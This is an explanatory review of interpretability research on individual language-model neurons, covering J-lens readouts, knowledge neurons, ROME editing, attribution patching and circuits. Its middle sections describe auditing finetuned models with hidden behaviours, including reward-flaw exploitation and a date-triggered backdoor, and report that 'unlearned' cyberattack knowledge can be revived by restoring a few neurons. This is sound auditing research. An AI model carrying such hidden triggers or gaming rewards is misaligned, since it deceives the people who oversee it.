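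The Jacobian is averaged over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to express a concept with how it uses the concept in that prompt. But an average can misrepresent individual cases. Here the average is 0.4, while the early neuron's actual effect on "John" is either 0.8 or 0. If the later neuron added 0.8 in half of the contexts and subtracted 0.8 in the others, the score would be zero even though the early neuron affected "John" in every context.

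The paper also reports that the basic J-lens has a direction only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and that most of the features the model represents lie outside the part of the space that the lens captures well. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise. If the same were true of Llama 3.1 8B, about 150,000 of its neurons would have no usable list.

Results on other models vary. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wrote one of the three invited commentaries Anthropic published on the paper, and it includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, calls the lens a "useful (but limited)" tool that can suggest hypotheses about unusual behaviour. The LessWrong post reports a failed replication on GPT-2.

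Elie reports further measurements in *J-space, open models*, but is not an expert in the field and let an AI model run most of the experiments. In six open models, at most a quarter of a small change's immediate effect on the output reached even the next token, and only 3% to 6% did in the deepest layers. A late neuron's J-lens list should therefore mostly reflect its effect on the token the model is about to produce. Elie also found that the matrix depends on the texts used for the average, so a neuron that works mainly in computer code might have a misleading list if the average came from ordinary prose.

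### One output for two unrelated questions

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream both when the model is asked about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at the two questions, and not at the neuron's output, would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

This example opens *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), one of two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program, published on 23 November. The automated description of the texts that activate the neuron, produced with the method of Choi and colleagues, does not mention "John".

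The sign of the neuron's activation also matters. When its gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds the opposite of its write vector. It therefore promotes "John", which is at the bottom of the write vector's token list. A researcher who read only the top of the list would miss the name or conclude that the neuron suppressed it.

Whether the "John" neuron is monosemantic depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes several criteria, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role. It argues that a unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron seems to fail the first of these two and, at least on these two questions, meet the second.

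Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' outputs with the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This is strong evidence against one version of the polysemanticity problem. If a write vector were a mixture of "John" and "purple", the neuron would add both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Such mixtures appear to be rare. But the figure is a share of cases, not of neurons. A neuron with unrelated concepts on its positive and negative poles would pass the test, because it would never add both at once. The J-lens could also miss a second concept that has no single-token name. And the result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons fire on a coherent set of texts, since the "John" neuron doesn't.

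### Does the same vector mean the same thing in every layer?

Shone and Dunlap concluded that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and most still promoted the words for their original concept, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The test addressed another objection to neurons, that concepts change their representation from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare.

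Some of this stability follows from the architecture. A vector added in layer 15 is normally still in the residual stream at layer 20, so adding it at layer 20 instead removes only the effect of the layers in between. Longer moves are a harder test because they remove or add the influence of many more layers.

The finding could be consistent with the reason for using the J-lens, which corrects for changes in representation across layers. The middle layers may share one way of representing concepts, which the layers near the output convert into another. The logit lens would then fail in the middle layers because it uses the output's representation. The workspace paper describes a similar pattern, in which concepts become readable only after the early layers and are replaced near the end by representations of the next word.

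Shone and Dunlap also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent related concepts.

### Neurons whose job is not to promote words

Some neurons have an important effect that no list of tokens would reveal. For example, the confidence neurons that Baroni and colleagues studied in GPT-2 work through the final normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier described such neurons and called them *entropy neurons* because they change how spread out the predicted probabilities are.

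An entropy neuron's write vector points mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so the neuron acts mainly by lengthening the residual stream, which increases the divisor in the final normalization. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with logits of 4 and 2, so the first has a probability of 0.88. If the neuron makes the divisor 1.5 times as large and changes nothing else, the logits fall to 2.67 and 1.33. The first token still ranks higher, but its probability falls to 0.79, so the model is less certain.

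To identify this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated the neurons both with the normalisation scale free to change and with it frozen. If freezing the scale removes most of the effect, the neuron must have been working mainly through the scale. They found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In one case study, these neurons adjusted the model's confidence when it was repeating a sequence from earlier in the text.

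The same study described *token frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If such a neuron adds 0.1 times the natural logarithm of the frequency, the logit of a word 100 times as common as another rises by 0.46 more. This moves the prediction towards the overall frequencies of words, which are a sensible guess when the context is little help. A token list for the neuron would show otherwise unrelated words, with very common ones at one end and very rare ones at the other.

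### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Other neurons only make sense when one compares their write vectors with their read vectors. Gerstner and Schütze calculated the cosine similarities between these vectors for gated neurons in 12 models. They call a neuron an *enrichment* neuron if it writes much the same direction it reads, strengthening something already in the stream, and a *depletion* neuron if it writes the opposite direction, weakening what it reads.

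A gated neuron can shrink the stream's component along a direction, whether that component is positive or negative. Let *u* be a vector of length 1, and suppose the neuron's up vector is *u* and its write vector is −*u*. If the gate's contribution is 0.25 and the stream has a component of 2 along *u*, the activation is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The neuron adds −0.5*u*, which shrinks the component by a quarter, to 1.5. If the component is −2 and the gate's contribution is the same, the activation is −0.5, so the neuron adds 0.5*u* and the component again shrinks by a quarter, to −1.5.

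If *u* were the direction for "again", the neuron would suppress "again" when the stream already pointed towards it and promote "again" when the stream pointed away. "Reduces whatever is already there along *u*" would therefore describe the neuron better than "suppresses 'again'" or "promotes 'again'". A token list would put "again" at the bottom, which would make the neuron look as if it only suppressed the word.

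Gerstner and Schütze found that enrichment neurons were most common in the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards depletion. They argue that enrichment neurons help build the representation of a concept, an early step in recalling facts about it. This explanation is less certain than the pattern, because a cosine similarity is computed from the weights and doesn't show when a neuron fires or whether its effect matters.

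### Testing neurons as detectors and controls

If descriptions of neurons are accurate, they should be enough to choose a neuron for a task. Shone and Dunlap's post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests this in open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts.

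The first task was to detect harmful text by how strongly the chosen neurons activated. This generally worked better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is encouraging for a method that needs no labels, since a trained classifier can adjust its weights to the exact task.

The second task was *steering*, which means adding a vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour. Steering vectors normally come from training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap used neurons' write vectors instead and found they worked about as well as trained methods. They describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context activates.

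Detection tests the part of the description that covers when a neuron fires, while steering tests the part that covers what it outputs. The stronger result for steering fits the view that outputs are easier to read than activation conditions, but the tasks and baselines differ too much for a direct comparison.

A selected neuron may also be unusual. The *Neuron Persona Library* website records a model's replies to "Who are you?" when each of the model's 442,368 feedforward neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Another 4% of replies were off-topic. Single neurons can therefore have dramatic effects, but most produced neither change. A forced activation may also be far outside a neuron's normal range, so the reply may not show what the neuron does in ordinary text.

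### Looking for hidden behaviour in finetuned models

Shone and Dunlap also compared finetuned models with their base versions, neuron by neuron, and found that finetuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If that holds generally, researchers can use descriptions of the original model's neurons to interpret what finetuning changed.

The researchers tested this by auditing 68 LoRA adapters, 凤凰网 reports. These are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while leaving the original weights unchanged. Of these, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as a false belief or a habit of exploiting flaws in a reward, and 10 were clean controls. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, did not know what the models had been trained to do. It examined each of the 58 models with hidden behaviours three times with each set of tools, making 174 audits per set.

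| Tools available to the auditor | Share of correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the direction that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Steering accounts for 21 points of the rise from 40% to 75%. The neuron readings added only the other 14, or about 24 correct audits. They might have added more if the auditor had received them before the steering tool, since the two may reveal some of the same information.

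In one model, the hidden behaviour was to talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still gave the right answer for this model all three times. Another instance of Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers, using descriptions of how each model had been trained.

Real hidden behaviours may be harder to find than these. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that finetuning on a narrow topic produces strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can detect. They suspect that overfitting causes these biases, which largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary pretraining data into the finetuning set. They therefore warn that narrowly finetuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins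 for models with broader training. Auditing narrowly finetuned models could make any method that reads internal changes look better than it would be in practice.

Studying neurons also helped explain why some attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge fail. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had been trained to remove knowledge about cyberattacks, a process called *unlearning*. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of 23 such models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. Four of the unlearning methods had greatly increased the activations of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. In several models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the correct answers the most probable again. This intervention is better evidence than a token list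 because it shows that changes in those neurons were helping to suppress the answers.

### When does the neuron fire?

A write vector contains no information about when its neuron will fire. Knowing that neuron 2760 adds "John" doesn't explain why it responds to both a hacking tool and a Gospel. Earlier layers may already have written something that points to the name in both cases, which the neuron then strengthens. Or the neuron may respond to two unrelated patterns that happen to have the same answer. Comparing its read vectors with the directions that earlier components write would help distinguish these possibilities.

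In the first layer, researchers can sometimes work out from the weights what makes a neuron fire. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates some of GPT-2 Small's attention heads as simple linear summaries of the surrounding text. These summaries and one short calibration text were enough to find neurons that respond to properties of the context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A neuron didn't need to be active on the calibration text to be found. The method works because a first-layer neuron's input comes only from the embeddings and one attention block. A neuron in layer 28 also receives input from every earlier head and neuron, so the same approach would be much harder there.

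For later layers, researchers still have to run the model on text and check whether a description predicts the activations. Tigges and colleagues do this, for example, by having a model simulate a neuron's activations. Such tests don't measure whether a description of the output is right. *Beyond Top Activations* notes that explanations of how a neuron's activation affects the model's output need a different kind of evaluation, which it leaves to future work.

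The gap matters most when one needs to know what makes a neuron fire. In the model that talked about Israeli food only in 2027, a neuron's write vector might point to food or Israel, but it could not reveal the date that triggered the behaviour.

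## Are facts stored in particular neurons?

If a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", something in its weights must link France to Paris. Factual recall is a convenient way to test whether particular neurons store knowledge, because researchers know the correct answer and can measure how its probability changes when they alter part of the model. Early results seemed to trace each fact to about four neurons. Later work suggests that recall usually depends on many more neurons, many of which are still interpretable.

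### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, started from the key-value memory account and looked for the neurons that express a given fact. They used a version of BERT with 36,864 feedforward neurons, which fills in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron at the position of the blank with a method called *integrated gradients*:

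$$\text{Attr}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's actual activation, and *P* is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the activation in brackets. The method raises the activation from zero to its actual value and adds up the effects on *P* along the way.

A gradient taken only at the actual activation can miss an important neuron. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.8 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 0.8. If the actual activation is 2, the gradient there is zero. But the gradient averages 0.25 between 0 and 2, so the integrated score is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability by the same amount. The score always equals this drop if the other neurons stay fixed and the integral is exact.

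For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron. They then kept only those that recurred across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, to exclude neurons that respond to grammar or wording. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. But they had adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average was between 2 and 5, so the small number is largely a result of their method.

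Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to the neurons with the highest activations changed the probability by less than 2% in both cases. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

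The 29% drop is weaker evidence than it seems. The method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability of the answer, so we would expect removing them together to lower it too. A 29% drop would also lower a probability of 0.6 only to about 0.43, so the model's ability to recall the fact must depend largely on other parts of the model.

The neurons' responses to new text provide more independent evidence. Dai and colleagues collected passages from the web and hid the answer in those that contained it. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on the passages with a hidden answer, compared with 0.019 on passages selected only for mentioning the fact's subject.

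They also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' write vectors, subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new one's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Editing a few neurons can therefore change some answers, but it failed in most cases.

### Tracing a fact through the model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looked for facts in whole feedforward blocks instead of single neurons. Its method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

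1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that state matters.

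On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feedforward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The researchers restored the feedforward or attention outputs of several neighbouring layers at once, so these two results point to a range of layers rather than a single one.

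A restored state might help only by identifying the subject, while the fact itself comes from elsewhere. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the feedforward outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so its earlier effect must have depended on the feedforward blocks above it. Restoring a state in higher layers still helped. Freezing attention instead made no similar difference.

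These results led them to propose that feedforward blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add information about its properties to the residual stream. In their account, attention in later layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new fact into a block

To test this hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which inserts a fact by changing the output matrix of one feedforward block. In ROME, the key is the block's entire pattern of neuron activations, whereas in the earlier key-value account each neuron had its own key.

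The researchers averaged the activation pattern at the subject's last token over several texts to get a key $k_*$. They then searched for an output vector $v_*$ that would make the model give the new answer while changing its predictions after "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible. Finally, they changed the matrix so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

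The matrix *C* records which activation patterns are common in Wikipedia text, and including it limits the damage to other associations.

Suppose a block has two neurons with write vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and *C* is the identity matrix. The subject's key is (1, 1), so the block outputs (1, 1), and we want (3, 1) instead. The formula changes the write vectors to (2, 0) and (1, 1), which add up to the desired output. A subject with key (1, −1) still gets its old output, (1, −1), but a subject with key (1, 0) now gets (2, 0) instead of (1, 0). The new fact is in neither neuron alone, and the edit affects other subjects whose keys overlap with the edited subject's key.

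Meng and colleagues compared editing methods on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table shows results for 7,500 of these statements in GPT-2 XL.

| Edit | New answer more probable than the old one | The same, for reworded prompts | Similar subjects for which the correct answer stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
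| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing knowledge neurons was only slightly better than doing nothing, although Dai and colleagues had developed the method for a different type of model. ROME worked on nearly all the prompts, including reworded ones, and had little effect on similar subjects. After the edit about Curie, for instance, the model described him as a physician but still gave the same field as before for another physicist, Robert Millikan.

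Meng and colleagues acknowledged the important limitation that each edit works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, which takes another edit.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

ROME's success seems to support causal tracing, since tracing pointed to the middle layers and edits there worked well. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether tracing and editing agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and many seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edit. If an edit has to be made where a fact is stored, editing the usual layers should work less well for these facts.

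The tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME achieved an average score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there wasn't much variation for tracing to explain. But if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is also weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

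Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing task that were closer to causal tracing. In one, they kept the noise on the subject and edited the model to restore the correct answer. Editing success was related to the tracing results in this version, but editing an early or middle layer for every fact still worked better than choosing layers from the tracing results. Causal tracing may therefore identify states that carry useful information without identifying the best weights to change.

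*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu et al., 2024) questions whether these methods find knowledge at all. Niu and colleagues found that the same editing methods could change grammatical behaviour that few people would call factual knowledge, such as whether a noun agrees in number with "this" or "these". They also argued that someone who had learned a new fact should be able to state it in reverse and recognise it when a synonym replaces one of its words, but edited models often failed such tests. In their view, feedforward weights store complex patterns of tokens that don't amount to knowledge.

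The grammar result shows that the methods don't pick out facts specifically. Whether the patterns count as knowledge depends partly on how we define knowledge, since a model could store "France → Paris" and "Paris → France" separately and still use both reliably.

### Adding up partly right answers

Another explanation is that the model recalls a fact by adding together the outputs of several different mechanisms, as Chughtai and colleagues (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts*. Some components promote many things associated with the subject, while others promote many answers of the kind requested. None of the mechanisms is enough on its own, but their contributions overlap on the correct answer.

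The following logits are invented to show how this could work for "The capital of France is".

| Candidate | Component that promotes French things | Component that promotes capitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Lyon | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Berlin | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| banana | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these were the only candidates, either component alone would give "Paris" a probability of 49%, tied with "Lyon" or "Berlin". Together they give it 96%. Neither component contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and both would help answer many other questions, so removing one would damage those answers too.

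The example suggests why edits can work in so many places. If an edit added 6 to the logit of "Berlin" for this prompt, the model would answer "Berlin" with 88% probability, even though the two components that favoured "Paris" would be unchanged. A real ROME edit acts earlier, at the subject's last token, but it too could override a fact without finding or removing the original association.

Chughtai and colleagues studied a small set of facts, so the additive pattern may not be universal, though they expect it to occur in other tasks.

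### The lookup itself

Addition can combine properties that the model has already retrieved, but it can't do all the retrieving. Imagine four athletes whose names combine two first names and two surnames:

| | Reed | Stone |
|---|---|---|
| **Alan** | basketball | baseball |
| **Brian** | baseball | basketball |

Suppose Alan Reed and Brian Stone play basketball, while Alan Stone and Brian Reed play baseball. Suppose also that each first name and each surname adds a fixed amount to a score that should be positive for basketball and negative for baseball. The basketball players' scores should then have a positive total, and the baseball players' scores a negative one. But the two totals must be equal, because both pairs contain the same four names. No choice of amounts can work, so the model needs a nonlinear step that responds to combinations of names, which feedforward neurons can provide.

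In *Fact Finding*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the lookup to several early feedforward layers, which combine the tokens of a name and add the athlete's sport to the residual stream, where a linear probe could read it. But they couldn't explain how the neurons in those layers perform the lookup. The evidence didn't fit a simple account in which each neuron recognises particular names.

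They suspected that the individual neurons might not represent anything recognisable. An algorithm for addition has intermediate steps, such as carrying a digit, that a researcher can look for. But an athlete's name doesn't imply a sport, so a network that memorises the sports of thousands of athletes may use whatever combinations of neurons give the right answers.

This failure is evidence that lookup is hard to interpret, but better methods might still find structure that the researchers missed.

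### Distributed is not the same as unreadable

Shone and Dunlap looked at what the neurons write and were more optimistic. They found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, which is evidence against each fact being stored in a small set. But most of those neurons represent related concepts, so Shone and Dunlap describe recall as following several interpretable paths.

A simple sum would produce the same pattern. Suppose 20 neurons each add 0.2 to the lead of "Paris" over its only rival, for a total lead of 4 and a probability of 98%. Removing five of them would reduce the lead to 3 and the probability only to 95%. Even removing all 20 would only leave the two answers tied. Yet each neuron might have a clear description, such as "French cities" or "European capitals".

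The fact in this example is distributed but readable. If it were unreadable, the same 20 neurons would each promote an arbitrary mixture of words, and only their sum would make sense. Counting how many neurons researchers must remove to erase the fact would give the same result in both cases, so the count doesn't show whether the neurons are interpretable.

But "related" is a loose standard. A neuron that promotes French cities has some connection to thousands of facts, and we can't tell from its description which of them the model has learned. To judge how strong the finding is, we would want to know how often randomly chosen neurons with similar activations would also count as related.

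Shone and Dunlap described the concepts that neurons contribute during recall, while Nanda and colleagues tried and failed to explain how neurons turn a particular name into the right property. The results are compatible because a model could do the lookup in a way that nobody can describe neuron by neuron and still write the result in a readable form.

Some recall may also be concentrated in fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons that carry the intermediate steps when a model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

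A single fact is hard to remove even if every neuron is readable, because the fact is spread across many neurons. Deleting all the neurons that help produce the answer "Paris" would damage other knowledge about France and capitals, while deleting only a few might leave the answer intact. Suppressing the answer is easier than removing everything that supports it, which may be why most of the unlearning methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed only to hide knowledge.

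## Which neurons produce a given prediction?

The most direct way to find the neurons behind a prediction is to remove them one at a time and see what changes. This takes a separate run of the model for every neuron, or 458,752 runs per prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. So researchers usually estimate each neuron's effect from a gradient, then test only the neurons with the highest estimates by removing them.

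### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

Let *m* be the output of interest, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The gradient $\partial m/\partial a_i$ measures how fast *m* changes as neuron *i*'s activation changes. If the gradient stayed the same all the way down to zero, removing the neuron would lower *m* by

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}.$$

A neuron with activation 4 and gradient 0.5 scores 4 × 0.5 = 2. One forward and one backward pass give this score for every neuron. Unlike direct logit attribution, the score includes the neuron's indirect effects through later blocks.

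Instead of setting an activation to zero, researchers can replace it with its value on a second prompt. If one prompt begins "The parents" and the other "The parent", the swap identifies neurons that respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. Running the model with the swapped activation is called *activation patching*. *Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effect of the swap, with the difference between the two activations in place of $a_i$.

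A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it can mispredict the effect of removing a neuron, which is a large change. In the earlier "Dublin" example, an important neuron had a gradient of zero because its effect had levelled off. Gated neurons have a similar problem because SiLU's slope is zero at its minimum, where the gate value is about −1.28. If the up value is 2, the neuron's activation there is −0.56, but a gradient-based score assigns no credit to whatever set the gate value.

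Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a gradient-based score can also miss a neuron whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose removing a neuron would lower *m* by 2 through one path and raise it by 1.5 through another, for a net drop of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the second effect as 2, the neuron's score is zero.

These errors can make the scores useless. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with real activation patching on 100 prompts in which the model had to identify who received an object. For the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006. This is the most extreme example the paper highlights, and it concerns the outputs of whole blocks, not single neurons.

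### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

One remedy is integrated gradients, the path-based method used to find the "knowledge neurons". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it for a network's inputs, where the scores add up exactly to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline where the path starts. This guarantee often fails when researchers apply the method to neurons inside the network. The method also takes more computation, since each point on the path needs its own backward pass.

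Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. It leaves the model's output unchanged but treats some quantities as constants when computing the gradient:

- the divisor in each normalisation step
- the attention weights
- the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ by which SiLU multiplies its input *z*

This last factor is about 0.22 at a gate value of −1.28. RelP holds it constant, so the slope is 0.22 instead of zero, and the gate value gets credit again.

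The product of the gate and up values still needs special treatment. The earlier neuron had a gate value of 3, an up value of 2 and an activation of 5.72. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 5.72 for the gate and 5.72 for the up value, which total twice the activation. RelP's "half rule" divides both by two. Without it, credit would double every time a path passed through a gated block.

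In the GPT-2 Large test, RelP raised the correlation with real patching from 0.006 to 0.956. It improved the scores for attention outputs much less.

Because RelP freezes these quantities, it gives a neuron no credit for changing where a later attention head attends. It probably also scores the confidence neurons far too low, since they act mainly through the final divisor. RelP is therefore a good way to choose candidate neurons, but their effects have to be tested by ablating them in the unmodified model.

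### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit *C* with two measures. *Faithfulness* is the share of the model's behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit, and *completeness* is the share that remains when they ablate the circuit itself:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

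Here *m*(*M*) is the output measure for the full model, *m*(∅) is its value with every component under study ablated, and *M* \ *C* is the model without the circuit. Suppose the logit for "are" is 4 higher than the logit for "is" in the full model, and the two are equal in the fully ablated model. If the difference is 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0.4 with the circuit removed, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

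Both measures are necessary because models often have backup neurons. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the right output, keeping only one gives a faithfulness near 1. But removing that group leaves the behaviour intact, so completeness is also near 1, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Earlier results suggested that neurons were a poor choice for building circuits. In the smallest Pythia model, about 100 features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same gap.

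Arora and colleagues closed this gap with two changes. First, they used the activations of the hidden units themselves. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong "neurons", the coordinates of the block's output after $W_{\text{out}}$ has mixed the hidden units together. These coordinates have no privileged basis. Second, they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which they had developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues.

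Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured its preference for "have" over "has". For each of four sentence types, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts that differed in grammatical number, kept the highest-scoring neurons and tested them on 40 new pairs. In these tests, they ablated each neuron by setting it to its average activation, not to zero.

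Circuits built from hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits, but using RelP eliminated the difference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. In these counts, the same neuron at two token positions counts as two. The SAEs had eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Results were similar in the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

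Some of the neurons had an obvious connection to the task. At the subject ("secretaries"), most of the important neurons were in the middle layers, including one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in the last few layers.

The sentences all followed simple templates, and the model only had to choose between two forms of a verb. A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, and the result for these is less encouraging. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

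### From Dallas to Austin

To study a task with an intermediate step, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they used RelP to find 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total logits of the top five answers, not counting 12 neurons that scored highly on every task.

The researchers used the automated descriptions by Choi and colleagues to pick out 23 neurons and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six groups in a different model, using an attribution graph made of learned features.

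The researchers then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the label suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group left the top answer unchanged.

One neuron in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. Its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions by scaling this neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value.

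The steering results are good evidence for the labels, since a mislabelled group would be unlikely to change the answer in the predicted way. But the results explain only part of the circuit. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions seemed meaningful, and the other 234 also scored above the threshold. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

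### Neurons that do arithmetic

Arithmetic allows a more thorough check because a researcher can run the model on every pair of numbers in a range and plot when each neuron is active. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama 3 8B and three other models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found that about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) per layer in the second half of the model were enough to reproduce most of its performance on simple sums. For each of the four operations, about 45% of the important neurons mattered only for that operation.

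Many of these neurons followed a simple rule, which the paper calls a heuristic. One in layer 24 is active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Several such rules together can solve 226 − 68, though no single one is enough. Suppose this neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 for every number from 140 to 160, and a third adds 1 for every number ending in 8. Then 158 gets 3, and no other number gets more than 2.

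Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. They defined the types after looking at activation patterns, so the figure partly reflects what people find easy to recognise. Ablation gave stronger evidence. Accuracy started at 95%, and removing all the neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that type should help with, and by less on other problems. When the model answered incorrectly, the relevant neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit, but there was no shortage of them.

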